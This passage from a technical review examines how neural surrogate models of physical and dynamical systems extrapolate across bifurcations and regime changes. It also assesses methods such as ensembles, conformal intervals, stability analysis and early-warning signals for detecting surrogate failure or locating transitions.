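A simulated flow can have hundreds of thousands of state variables, while the Lorenz system has three. Near a simple bifurcation, this difference matters less because usually only a few patterns in the flow grow or decay slowly, and the rest follow them. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) points out that many reduced models, neural or classical, perform well if the solutions lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. The benchmark findings should carry over to such cases. But surrogates of large systems usually have to compress the state, and training runs can require so much computation that few of them lie near the bifurcation.

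### A nerve model with five parameters

The FitzHugh–Nagumo equations describe the voltage u across a nerve cell's membrane and a slower recovery variable v, both of which vary along a line:

∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u + u − u³/3 − v, ∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + (u + a − bv)/τ.

D_u and D_v set how fast u and v spread, τ sets how slowly v reacts, and a and b determine the fixed point. Franck and Li (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics*, trained a Fourier neural operator on these equations. Each layer splits the fields into waves, multiplies the longest ones (here the 16 lowest frequencies) by learned weights and adds the waves up again. A small second network turns the five parameters into a scale and a shift for each layer's output. This gives the parameters more influence than appending them as inputs, but less than using a hypernetwork, because the Fourier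 weights don't change with the parameters. Inside the training range, the one-step error in u was 0.067 per cent with this design and 0.086 per cent with the parameters appended as inputs.

The training set had 6,400 runs, all at parameter values where the cell fires rhythmically. The table gives the one-step errors and how far each test lies outside the training range, relative to the width of that range.

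| Test | Distance outside | Error in u | Error in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | None | 0.067% | 0.080% |
| Weak diffusion (D_u = 0.005, D_v = 0.002) | 6–7% | 0.71% | 0.81% |
| Strong diffusion (D_u = 0.15, D_v = 0.08) | 56–67% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Slow recovery (τ = 30) | 53% | 0.053% | 0.107% |
| b = 0.05 | 13% | 0.036% | 0.036% |

Franck and Li attribute the errors under changed diffusion to sharp gradients, because the network cuts off the short wavelengths needed to represent them. This could explain the errors under weak diffusion, but the error is largest under strong diffusion, which smooths the fields.

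The rate at which waves decay better explains the result for strong diffusion. On a line of length 1, diffusion multiplies a wave with k cycles by exp(−D(2πk)²Δt) in each time step. With k = 5 and Δt = 0.01, this factor falls from 0.37 at D = 0.1, the edge of the training range for D_u, to 0.23 at D = 0.15. The network has to extrapolate a different curve for every wavelength, but it can only rescale and shift layers whose Fourier weights are fixed. In the weak-diffusion test, the factor changes only from 0.91 to 0.95.

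The test at τ = 30 is much easier than its distance from the training values suggests, because the equations contain 1/τ. In training, 1/τ ran from 1 down to 0.05, and in the test it falls only to 0.033, a further change of less than 2 per cent of the range covered in training. Good extrapolation in τ is therefore weak evidence that the network can extrapolate in general.

None of these parameter tests crossed a bifurcation. Diffusion does not affect the spatially uniform fixed point, and the changes in τ and b leave it unstable, so the cell keeps firing. The quiet regime requires a larger a. With b = 0.3 and τ = 10, the fixed point becomes stable at a ≈ 0.785, but the training values of a end at 0.1. Franck and Li trained a separate network for the quiet regime instead of testing the first one there.

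The rollouts are also too short to test the attractor. Their errors stay below 1 per cent, but they last only half a time unit. When a and b are close to zero, one firing cycle takes about 6.7 time units at τ = 1 and almost 50 at τ = 20, so a rollout covers less than a tenth of a cycle.

The second network, for the quiet regime, passed a harder test. In this regime, a stimulus below a threshold of about 0.7 dies away, and a stronger one sets off a pulse that travels along the line. The network trained only on stimuli strong enough to start a pulse, yet it reproduced the threshold and the return to rest below it. Franck and Li call this a saddle-node transition, but the parameters stay the same and the resting state is stable on both sides of the threshold. The network therefore predicted an unseen transient rather than an unseen attractor. A travelling pulse may have supplied enough information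 for this, because at any moment some points along the line are at rest, others are rising and others are recovering.

### Hysteresis in a fusion plasma

In a tokamak, a reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, the divertor is the region where escaping heat and particles reach a solid target. At the same upstream plasma density, the temperature at the target can differ depending on whether the density has been rising or falling.

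In *Fast Dynamic 1D Simulation of Divertor Plasmas with Neural PDE Surrogates*, Poels, Derks and colleagues (2023) reproduced this loop with a surrogate that advances the plasma's state 2 milliseconds at a time. They trained it on 300 simulations in which the upstream density rose or fell across its full range at various speeds. On test runs, the average error in the target temperature was 0.17 electronvolts.

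They then retrained the surrogate without certain values of the heat flux and the carbon concentration. At a withheld combination inside the range, the surrogate still produced the loop, with small artefacts, but linear interpolation between neighbouring simulations did not produce it at all.

Linear interpolation fails because it averages jumps that occur in different places. Suppose the temperature falls from 10 to 2 electronvolts at a density of 3.0 in one simulation and 3.4 in its neighbour. For a case halfway between the two simulations, the true jump might be at 3.2, but the average has smaller jumps at 3.0 and 3.4 and a plateau between them at 6 electronvolts, a temperature that neither simulation has there. The surrogate avoids this because it carries the plasma's current state forward, and that state determines which branch the plasma is on.

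The training runs crossed the jump many times, so this success does not show that a surrogate can predict an unseen jump. The surrogate only had to shift the jump to a new density, much as PHLieNet reproduced both Lorenz regimes after training on both. Outside the training range of heat flux and carbon concentration, the surrogate's errors were much larger, and in some cases linear extrapolation did better. Part of the loop could also come from the plasma lagging behind the changing density, rather than from two coexisting stable states. Slower ramps would separate the two causes, because the part caused by lag would shrink and the part caused by coexisting states would remain.

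### Flow surrogates that lose the oscillation

The Reynolds number, Re, is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a flow. At low Re, the wake behind a cylinder is steady. Above a critical Re, the wake oscillates and sheds vortices alternately from the two sides of the cylinder. This transition is a Hopf bifurcation in a system with very many variables.

In *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions*, Winkler and Stoll (2026) simulated such a wake 920 times, at Re from 33 to 333. The wake starts to oscillate at Re of about 47. For the extrapolation test they withheld the 200 runs with Re of 273 or more, so the surrogates had to predict faster and stronger shedding but no new regime. The table compares the share of the oscillation's power that each surrogate kept. The first three models work on a version of the flow compressed to 32 numbers, and the last row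 shows the effect of compressing and decompressing the true flow without any prediction.

| Surrogate | Power kept, inside | Power kept, outside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, step by step | 90% | 75% | 1.29 |
| S4D, whole run at once | 0% | 0% | 1.14 |
| GRU, whole run at once | 3% | 17% | 1.22 |
| Uncompressed, whole run at once | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.10 |
| Compression alone | 91% | 74% | 0.29 |

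The error is the root-mean-square difference in velocity, and the surrogate with the lowest error outside the range has lost almost all of the oscillation. Winkler and Stoll explain this by considering a point where the true velocity is A sin(ωt). A prediction of zero has an error of A/√2. A prediction with the right size and frequency but a phase error φ has an error of √2 A|sin(φ/2)|, which is larger when φ exceeds a sixth of a cycle. A surrogate in the wrong regime can therefore have a lower squared error than one that has only the timing wrong.

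The same effect can occur in training. A surrogate that minimises squared error tends to predict the average of the outcomes consistent with its inputs, and averaging over an uncertain phase removes the oscillation. A step-by-step surrogate has the current phase in its input, which helps prevent this. Winkler and Stoll also trained the step-by-step models with a penalty against settling on the average flow, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stepping.

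Averaging is just as harmful at a pitchfork bifurcation, where the average of the two stable states at ±√p is zero, the unstable state between them. In a large system, every part must also settle on the same branch. *Bi-FORK* (2026) addresses this by generating the whole trajectory at once, so that one choice of branch applies everywhere and at all times.

The last row of the table points to a cause of failure that the benchmark systems do not have. The step-by-step S4D model kept as much power outside the range as the compression allows, so the loss there comes mainly from the encoder, which was trained on slower flows. A better model of the dynamics could not restore the lost power.

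Winkler and Stoll's other test case shows that a surrogate can remain nearly as accurate on inputs larger than those in training. The case is a thin liquid film between a rotating wafer and a polishing pad. Its equations are linear in the speed of rotation, so a higher speed mostly rescales the same flow. Testing the best surrogate at higher speeds than in training therefore raised its error in the accumulated shear stress only from 2.7 to 3.2 per cent.

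A larger input can still be difficult when the dynamics change with it. In *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, Shi (2026) trained surrogates of a forced two-dimensional flow at Re of about 1,000 and tested them at 10,000, but did not identify a bifurcation between the two. After ten steps of closed-loop rollout, the average error was 46.7 per cent for a Fourier neural operator and 34.7 per cent for a U-Net, a convolutional network that combines coarse and fine scales. Assuming no change gave an error of 61 per cent. Training one U-Net for 50 passes through the data instead of 10 cut its error at the training Re from 3.3 to 1.5 per cent, but its error at the higher Re was still 33.9 per cent. As in the benchmark experiments, accuracy inside the training range poorly predicted accuracy outside it.

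### Flow tests that involve a change of regime

*RheOPT* (2026) tests surrogates of a fluid whose viscosity depends on how fast it is sheared. Its wake begins to shed vortices at Re of about 30. Surrogates trained from scratch on 12 or fewer simulations predicted no oscillation at any Re. Surrogates pretrained on ordinary fluids and then fine-tuned on the same numbers of simulations reproduced both the onset and the rise in frequency with Re. Wakes of ordinary fluids also shed vortices, so the surrogates probably learned to oscillate during pretraining, and fine-tuning only had to adjust the onset and frequency. Pretraining is a practical way to supply missing knowledge about a regime, but it requires existing simulations of that regime in a related system.

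Pulsating flow in a pipe can stay turbulent, become smooth again (relaminarise) or switch intermittently between the two. *Generalization Capability of Deep Learning for Predicting Drag Reduction* (2025) compares a training set without relaminarising and intermittent flows with one that includes a single example of each. The network predicted these regimes well only after training on the examples. Zhai and colleagues similarly tested whether transformers could predict a transition in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation that was absent from their training data. Adding the two pipe-flow examples also made the network's predictions for fully turbulent flows more like smooth flow, so a single network can confuse regimes even when it has been trained on all of them.

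The cause of a failure can be hard to identify when the simulations are large. *Forward and Inverse Mantle Convection with Neural Operators* (2026) describes a surrogate of the slow circulation of rock inside a planet. Its control parameter is the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly heating drives the flow. The surrogate became unstable at half the lowest training value, still well above the critical value at which convection stops. The paper leaves open whether the surrogate extrapolates badly or whether some other bifurcation lies outside the training range. Running the original simulator at a few Rayleigh numbers between the training range and the point of failure would help distinguish these explanations. If the flow changes only gradually there, the cause is poor extrapolation.

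*Surrogate normal-forms for the numerical bifurcation and stability analysis of navier-stokes flows* (2025) notes that learned models of flows generally do not preserve symmetries exactly. Even a small violation removes the branching point of a pitchfork bifurcation, as in the one-variable example.

*Machine learning in fluid dynamics* (2025) suggests that a model that works outside its training range is generally interpolating in coordinates it has learned. This fits the pretrained wake models, since an unfamiliar fluid may resemble a familiar one at a different Re. It also means that distance in the control parameter alone does not show how far a surrogate is extrapolating.

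### Circuits and other measured systems

Electronic circuits are convenient for laboratory tests because an experimenter can set a resistance, record thousands of cycles and check a model's prediction at another resistance. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring bifurcation diagrams of two distinct chaotic systems by a single machine*, trained one reservoir computer on recordings from a Chua circuit and a Rössler circuit. The reservoir has one extra input for the control parameter and another that identifies the circuit. From a few sampled states of each circuit, it reproduced the long-run statistics of states outside its training data, and Guo and colleagues used it to rebuild both bifurcation diagrams.

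This shows that the parameter-input method can work despite the noise and imperfect components of real circuits, and that one set of random internal weights can serve two different systems. It is weaker evidence for extrapolation if the sampled states are spread across the diagram, because the reservoir then mostly interpolates.

Some state variables often can't be measured directly. The state of a Chua circuit consists of two voltages and a current. In the circuit built for *Variability of echo state network prediction horizon for partially observed dynamical systems* (2023), the experimenters measured the two voltages directly but had to calculate the current from the voltage across an 83-ohm resistor. An error of 1 millivolt in that voltage becomes an error of about 12 microamperes in the current. In many natural systems no such calculation is possible, so the surrogate has to infer the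 hidden variables from a history of measurements. As discussed earlier, using a history can make the surrogate unstable away from the data and less reliant on the parameter input.

Errors in the recorded control parameter make the system seem less sensitive to that parameter than it is. Suppose each run has one noisy reading of p, and the noise has variance s² while the true values of p have variance S². On average, the noise multiplies the slope of a straight-line fit by S²/(S² + s²). Take dx/dt = px − x³, with p spread evenly between −1 and −0.2, and noise whose standard deviation is half that of p. The slope shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and the fitted coefficient of x is −0.6 + 0.8(p + 0.6). It reaches zero at p = 0.15 instead of p = 0, so the surrogate predicts the pitchfork too late. More runs make the estimate less variable but do not remove this bias. Repeated readings of p in each run would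 reduce it.

Random fluctuations in the parameter itself can be less of a problem if their values are recorded. *Next-Generation Reservoir Computing for Dynamical Inference* (2025) trained a reservoir on a simulated Rössler system whose control parameter fluctuates rapidly. Near the parameter values used in training, the reservoir still reproduced the behaviour that occurs when the parameter is constant. The fluctuations may even help, in the same way as random forcing of the state.

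A slow drift in an unknown parameter is harder to handle because the surrogate has no parameter input. *Prediction of Unobserved Bifurcation by Unsupervised Extraction* (2024) proposes using a reservoir to extract the slow change from the time series and then predicting a bifurcation that has not yet occurred. This prediction assumes that the drift will continue in the same way, so it can fail even if the surrogate has learned the dynamics correctly, for example if the drift stops before the critical value.

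### When the critical value is unknown

For the Lorenz system, a short formula gives the value of ρ at which the fixed points lose their stability. For a large simulation, researchers usually have to estimate the critical value from runs on both sides of it, and the computing time required limits how precisely they can do so. *Supervised machine learning of compressible flow past a rotating cylinder* (2026) uses 101 simulations with Re from 1,000 to 6,000, spaced 50 apart on average, which took about a million core hours in total. At Re of about 5,650, regular vortex shedding gives way to more complex oscillations. A neural network trained on the simulations predicts the flow at intermediate values of Re. These predictions can show where another simulation would be useful, but they cannot by themselves locate the bifurcation more precisely, because the network can place a smooth transition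 anywhere in a gap between two simulations.

Run length also affects the estimate. Just above a Hopf bifurcation, the oscillation grows at a rate roughly proportional to the distance from the critical value. If the rate rises by 0.01 per unit of Re, a disturbance needs about 69 time units to grow a thousandfold at 10 units above the critical Re, and about 690 at 1 unit above it. In a run of 100 time units, the flow at 1 unit above would still look steady. A surrogate that matched those runs perfectly would begin to oscillate at too high a value of Re.

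In a measured system, noise can push the state from one basin into another before the original attractor disappears. A drifting parameter can instead delay the shift, as in the Lorenz run with falling ρ. The parameter value at the time of a single observed shift is therefore a poor estimate of the critical value.

The Atlantic overturning circulation combines these difficulties. Zhai and colleagues give it as a possible example of a saddle-node collapse, but continuous measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004 and contain no collapse. Temperature and freshwater input change together, so it is unclear which single quantity to treat as the control parameter. Early-warning indicators may suggest that the circulation is losing stability, but nobody can check a predicted critical value against the real ocean in advance.

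Researchers can, however, test a surrogate of a climate model. They would train it only on runs in which the circulation survives, then compare the freshwater input at which the circulation collapses in the surrogate with the value in the climate model. The test should also include settings at which the circulation survives, to count false alarms. Accuracy at unseen levels of warming would not be enough, because if the circulation stays the same, the surrogate may only be extrapolating to a larger input, not across a regime shift. Even a surrogate that passed would reproduce only the climate model's critical value, which may differ from the ocean's.

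## Tests of methods that detect failure or locate a bifurcation

Users of a surrogate at a new parameter value need to know whether to trust it there, and often whether the real system has a bifurcation nearby. These two questions can have different answers. PHLieNet lost most of its accuracy outside its training range on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has no bifurcation there, but it worked on both sides of the Lorenz transition, which its training data covered. Distance checks, ensembles, prediction intervals and residuals are used to judge whether to trust the surrogate, while stability analysis, weight sensitivity and early-warning signals are used to look for a bifurcation.

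### Distance from the training data

The easiest check is whether p lies inside the training range, but its distance outside that range is a poor guide to the size of the error. This distance depends on how the parameter is written. In the nerve model, τ = 30 lay far outside the range but 1/τ was barely outside it, and the surrogate stayed accurate. The effect of distance also varies between networks. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) tested several networks on robots with design parameters at increasing distances outside the training range. The error of a plain DeepONet levelled off with distance, and far outside the range it was the most accurate network. Trede and colleagues' untested formula for the reliable extrapolation range uses the learned Jacobian instead of a distance.

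*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) measures how far each of a surrogate's predicted states lies from the nearest state in the training data. It sets an alarm threshold for this distance on separate calibration data, so that a chosen share of ordinary cases passes.

In a rollout, this check can miss a wrong regime. Suppose a surrogate of dx/dt = px − x³ was trained only on negative p and still sends every state to the origin at p = 0.25. Its rollout ends where the training states are most concentrated, so the distance is close to zero, while the real system moves to 0.5 or −0.5. Distances computed for the real system's states would reveal the change, but those states must be measured first.

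Distance from the training data can also raise false alarms, because a network may lose little accuracy on unfamiliar states. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) kept the equations and parameters fixed and changed only the starting states. For the Gray–Scott equations, which describe two reacting chemicals, it trained networks on randomly perturbed states and tested them on starting states shaped like lines or blobs. One network, me-UNet, lost relatively little accuracy, but several others got much worse on at least one of the two systems tested.

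Rocha and colleagues show that the inputs furthest from the training data can be ones whose answers the data determine. They trained on sin(x² + y²) at radii from 1 to 2.2 and tested at radii up to 4. Because the sine repeats, anyone who has found the formula can work out 56.3 per cent of the distant answers from the training data. These test points were further from the training data on average than the other distant points (1.16 against 0.82), so a distance threshold tends to reject them first.

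### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of surrogates that differ in their initial weights, training samples or architecture. The spread of their predictions is used as an estimate of the error. The reasoning is that training data constrain all members to the same prediction where the data are plentiful, but not where they are scarce.

Ensembles estimate error reasonably well when the test cases resemble the training data. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) found that their estimates of the overall error were reliable on the Allen–Cahn equation, which models how two phases separate. On coarse grids, usually fewer than one in ten estimates of the 80th-percentile error were off by more than 10 per cent.

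Ensembles can also be useful somewhat outside the training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared them with a Gaussian process, a method whose uncertainty grows by design with distance from the data. Outside the training region, the Gaussian process was more accurate, but the ensemble's uncertainty matched its errors better than the Gaussian process's uncertainty matched its own.

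Disagreement between learned dynamics models can become a poor indicator of their error when inputs are unusual. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) used five models that predict how a scene responds to actions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 for actions typical of the task and 0.027 for random ones.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, changed the physics of a simulation in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Their three surrogates predict the block's motion from three recent images and the robot's own motion. Friction is not an input, so it acts as a hidden control parameter. The table gives each quantity relative to its value in the same run without the change.

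| Change | Error in the block's position | One-step residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction switched from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. Changing the lighting, which does not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13 per cent, more than any physical change did.

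Khan and Šiljak traced this to how the surrogates used their input. When they replaced the past images with copies of the current one, the one-step error changed by at most a few per cent, even on the slippery floor. The surrogates evidently did not use the block's past motion, which is the only sign of changed friction, so the change could not make their predictions diverge. A more varied ensemble would have the same problem if its members left out the same information. A surrogate that receives p is better able to detect a change, because a new value of p is an unfamiliar input. But if p drifts unrecorded, that surrogate has the same problem as these three.

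Ensemble members can also share an error for reasons unrelated to hidden parameters. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) combined several architectures, including a Fourier neural operator and a U-Net, and found that their errors had a correlation of about 0.9. If each member has a typical error e and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of very many members has an error of e√r, while individual members differ from that average by e√(1 − r). With r = 0.9 these are 0.95e and 0.32e, so the spread is only a third of the error it is supposed to estimate.

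That correlation was measured inside the training distribution, and disagreement between networks can understate their error by more outside it. In Rocha and colleagues' test on the repeating function, the disagreement among six networks was less than a quarter of their error. On another function it was 9 per cent of their error, because every ReLU network continued in a straight line in the same direction.

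In some collapse experiments, all members of an ensemble predicted the wrong regime. Zhai and colleagues' 50 transformers for the Ikeda map, treated here as an ensemble, all predicted that the system would survive. In the predator–prey model, none of the five Neural ODEs trained only on steady states predicted the collapse. By contrast, near the true critical value, some of Kong and colleagues' food-chain reservoirs predicted survival and others predicted collapse, so their disagreement there was a useful warning. Someone with data from only one side of the bifurcation cannot tell from an ensemble's agreement whether its members are right or share a bias.

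In a chaotic regime, ensemble members with the correct attractor still drift apart within a few Lyapunov times, so a large spread in the state is no sign of failure. Their long-run distributions are more informative, as is the share of members that end at a fixed point, on a cycle or in chaos.

A single network can also produce a range of predictions. *UP-dROM* (Zighed, Thome and colleagues, 2025) compresses each flow field into a probability distribution instead of a single point, so rollouts from different samples can differ. The wake in its test begins to oscillate at Re of about 60. The uncertainty was lowest at the training values of Re and highest at Re = 50, on the steady side of the bifurcation.

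In a later test, reported in *Efficient Adaptation of ROMs for Unsteady Flows Using Data Assimilation*, Zighed, Nóvoa and colleagues (2026) trained a network at Re = 90 and 120 and tested it at seven values from 80 to 140. Uncertainty and error followed a similar pattern, and both were highest at 140, although no bifurcation lies in that range. The high uncertainty at Re = 50 in the earlier test could therefore reflect either the change of regime or the distance from the training data. Since all samples come from one network, they share its bias, so this method could fail to flag a prediction of the wrong regime, as an ensemble could.

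### Calibrated prediction intervals

Split conformal prediction uses past errors to set an interval around each new prediction. The method sets aside n calibration cases, computes the surrogate's absolute error on each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 90 per cent coverage, the interval's half-width is the error at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, which is the 19th smallest for n = 20. If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, at least 90 per cent of intervals contain the true value on average, however poor the surrogate is.

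Conformal prediction comes close to its target coverage inside the training range. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports 89.11 per cent coverage against a target of 90 with 200 calibration cases, and warns that new operating conditions can void the guarantee. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026), the intervals covered 17 of 18 tests inside the training range of two surrogates and none of 14 outside it, where the errors were at least nine times the intervals' half-width. The paper also computes certified bounds separately for each output, and these contained the true value in every case.

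*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found the same pattern on seven datasets. Coverage held without a shift, fell under a mild one and fell sharply under a strong one. No method kept its target coverage under the strongest shift unless it could withhold predictions.

Dynamical surrogates raise two further problems. First, the coverage guarantee is an average over calibration cases. If p is spread evenly over the training range and a tenth of that range lies close to a bifurcation, a surrogate could be wrong throughout that tenth and still reach 90 per cent coverage. Reporting coverage separately for each part of the range would expose this. Second, one-step intervals are not valid for closed-loop rollout, where the inputs no longer resemble the calibration data. The calibration errors have to come from complete rollouts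 of the same length.

### Residuals from new measurements

The one-step residual is the difference between the predicted state and the state the real system then reaches. In the robot experiment, it rose in all three cases in which the error rose, because it uses the actual outcome. Since it requires that outcome, it can show that a surrogate has stopped working in a system that is already running, but not whether the surrogate would work at a parameter value that nobody has tried.

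Near a bifurcation, a one-step residual may also be too small to notice. The earlier saddle-node surrogate's rate of change is always 0.01 too low, so its residual is the same at p = 1 as at p = 0.005, where the surrogate has no attractor.

Comparing longer predictions separates the two cases. When the surrogate starts at the true fixed point and runs for 10 time units, its error is 0.005 at p = 1 and 0.065 at p = 0.005. Alternatively, averaging many one-step residuals reveals a small constant bias. If each measured rate has an independent random error of 0.05, the average of 100 residuals has a standard error of 0.005, so a bias of 0.01 starts to be detectable.

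### Stability analysis of the learned model

A trained surrogate is a dynamical system with a known formula, so one can compute its bifurcations without waiting for long rollouts to settle. The steps for a learned vector field are as follows.

1. Solve f(x, p) = 0 at one parameter value, for example with Newton's method, to find a fixed point.
2. Compute the Jacobian there by automatic differentiation, and then its eigenvalues.
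3. Change p slightly, use dx*/dp = −J⁻¹ ∂f/∂p to guess the new fixed point, and solve again.
4. Repeat along p. A real eigenvalue that reaches zero usually marks a saddle-node or pitchfork bifurcation, and a complex pair that crosses the imaginary axis marks a Hopf bifurcation.

At a saddle-node bifurcation, the branch of fixed points turns back and the Jacobian J has no inverse. Continuation software follows the branch past this point by treating the parameter p as another unknown and stepping along the branch. It also finds the unstable fixed points, which an ordinary rollout never shows.

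For a limit cycle, the eigenvalues are replaced by multipliers, the factors by which small disturbances grow or shrink over one cycle. In continuous time, these are the eigenvalues of the matrix M obtained by integrating dM/dt = J(x(t))M once around the cycle, starting from the identity matrix. One multiplier is always 1 and corresponds to a shift along the cycle. The cycle is stable if all the others lie inside the unit circle, and its period doubles when one of them leaves the circle through −1.

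For a cycle in discrete time, one multiplies the Jacobians at its successive points. For the two-step cycle of the logistic map, this product is 4 + 2p − p². It equals 1 at p = 3, where the cycle appears, and −1 at p = 1 + √6 ≈ 3.449, where the next period doubling occurs.

The calculation is larger for surrogates with memory. For example, the state of PHLieNet's Lorenz forecaster consists of the last 32 Lorenz states, or 96 numbers, and some of the forecaster's eigenvalues have no counterpart in the real system. The method also misses boundary crises and homoclinic connections unless one follows the trajectories that leave each saddle.

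Even a precise calculation finds only the model's bifurcations, which the system may have at different parameter values or not at all. When Sisodia and Jalan applied this analysis to a reservoir, they found its transition at 3.62, while the system's is at 3.6. The error can be much larger where eigenvalues change slowly with p. At the Hopf point of the Lorenz system, the critical pair of eigenvalues is about ±9.6i, and its real part rises by only 0.030 per unit of ρ. An error of 0.01 in a surrogate's real part, about a thousandth of the eigenvalue's size, therefore moves its Hopf point by about 0.33 in ρ. That is about half the width of the window in which chaos and stable fixed points coexist.

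One can check the learned model's eigenvalues at the training parameter values by comparing their real parts with the rates at which small disturbances of the real system decay. Repeating the analysis for each member of an ensemble gives a range of critical values, but a bias shared by all members would shift the whole range. The result is therefore best used to choose where to run the next simulation or experiment.

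### Weight sensitivity

Göbel and Cheng read bifurcations from the weights that JEPAWG generates for each p. They measure how fast these weights change:

G(p) = √( Σₖ (dθₖ/dp)² ),

where θₖ is the k-th generated weight after rescaling. With several control parameters, the sum also runs over the parameters. G should peak where the attractor changes abruptly, because the best weights can then jump along with the training trajectories.

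The Lorenz peak mentioned earlier, at ρ = 24.51 ± 0.23, is the average over five trainings of JEPAWG. The Hopf point, at 24.74, is one standard deviation above this mean, and the chaotic set becomes attracting about two standard deviations below it, near 24.05. The result therefore locates the transition but does not show which of the two changes causes the peak. All five trainings used the same fine-tuned networks, so the spread leaves out any variation between sets of networks. When σ varied too, the ridge of high G followed the Hopf curve for σ below 13 and moved towards the onset of chaos at larger σ. In the Brusselator, the ridge followed the Hopf curve b = 1 + a².

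For the Hénon map, G peaked near each of the first five period doublings.

| Doubling | True a | Peak of G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.36749 | 0.4159 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.91250 | 0.9242 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.02585 | 1.02649 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.05112 | 1.05116 |
| 16 to 32 | 1.05656 | 1.05665 |

The ratios of successive gaps between the peaks are 4.97, 4.15 and 4.49, compared with 4.81, 4.49 and 4.65 for the true values. G showed only a step at the sixth doubling and nothing at the seventh.

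This test used prior knowledge of the cascade. Göbel and Cheng spaced their 1,540 networks evenly in u = log₁₀(1.05805 − a), where 1.05805 is the value of a at which chaos begins. They also computed G with respect to u, which affects where its peaks fall, because the derivative with respect to u equals the derivative with respect to a multiplied by a factor proportional to 1.05805 − a. To do the same for an unknown cascade, one would first have to estimate where it ends.

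The third result concerns a global bifurcation. At σ ≈ 10.17 and ρ ≈ 30.87, the Lorenz system has a Bykov T-point, a heteroclinic connection around which curves of homoclinic bifurcations spiral. Near it, small parameter changes repeatedly alter the order in which trajectories visit the two lobes, but the eigenvalues at the fixed points don't indicate this. G was raised in a ring around this point, which shows that the dynamics reorganise there, but identifying the type of bifurcation requires a separate calculation.

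The signal depends on how the weights are produced. PHLieNet's weights show no peak at the Lorenz transition. The fine-tuned weights show none either, because noise from the individual training runs hides it. When Göbel and Cheng trained the whole map from ρ to the weights in one step, without JEPAWG's weight encoder, a peak appeared near the Hopf point, but others of similar or greater height appeared elsewhere. G therefore depends on both the dynamics and the training method, so a new application first needs a test on a known bifurcation.

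The method's largest restriction is that it needs training data on both sides of the transition. It can narrow down the location of a bifurcation only within the sampled range, because no data constrain the weights outside it. It also cannot separate two transitions that are closer together than adjacent training values, and a peak may mark a rapid change in the trajectories without any bifurcation.

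With runs at hundreds of parameter values, one could instead compute the Wasserstein distance between the state distributions at neighbouring values, without any networks. This would be a useful baseline for the Hopf points but less suitable for the T-point, because the distance ignores the order in which trajectories visit the lobes.

### Early-warning signals

Early-warning signals are computed from measurements of the real system and need data from only one side of a transition. As a system approaches many kinds of bifurcation, it recovers more slowly from disturbances. For one variable under random forcing, dy = −αy dt + σ dW, where α is the recovery rate, the correlation between measurements taken a time Δ apart is exp(−αΔ), and the variance is σ²/(2α). If α falls from 1 to 0.1 and Δ = 1, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold.

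Bury and colleagues (2021) trained neural classifiers for the same purpose. According to Göbel and Cheng, the training data were noisy simulations of normal forms, the simplest equations that undergo each type of bifurcation. The classifiers learned to detect the slowing down and identify the type of bifurcation. A 2023 extension covered period doublings in discrete-time maps but explicitly excluded global bifurcations. Such a classifier relies on features that simulated transitions share, so unlike a surrogate, it does not have to learn the particular system.

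*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reviews later classifiers and finds that they can warn earlier than the standard statistics. They remain prone to false alarms, especially on data unlike their training set, and must be trained on many kinds of series in which no transition follows. Some give a probability of 1 well before the transition, which is hard to interpret when future forcing could still change.

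Even a good classifier raises many false alarms if transitions are rare. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of coming transitions, gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of other cases, and 5 per cent of systems are approaching a transition. Then only 32 per cent of its alarms are correct. Testing it only on systems that tipped would not reveal this.

Changes in measurement can also look like a loss of stability. Chen and Tung (2023), in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, examined an earlier analysis of eight ocean records whose variance had risen over time. They sampled climate-model output that had no warning signal as sparsely as the real ocean had been measured in each period. The sampled output showed a warning signal, so an increase in measurement coverage alone can produce one.

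*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes cases where the warning comes late or not at all. In a simulated saddle-node bifurcation under fast forcing, the variance and correlation rose clearly only long after the system had passed the critical value. A poorly chosen measurement can also show no warning. In several climate models, the volume transport of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the obvious measure of its strength, gives no signal before a collapse. Even a genuine signal does not show which state will follow when several are possible. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most of these methods apply only near the tipping point.

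Predicting when a transition will happen requires extrapolating the recovery rate α, and the result depends on the assumed type of bifurcation. In dx/dt = p − x², α = 2√p. If p falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 time units, α is 2 at the start and 1.41 halfway through. Extending a straight line through these two values of α², which suits a saddle-node bifurcation, correctly predicts a transition at time 100, while doing the same with α, which suits a Hopf bifurcation, predicts one at time 171. Du Plessis and colleagues list other causes of failure, such as forcing that reverses direction or a different eigenvalue becoming the critical one.

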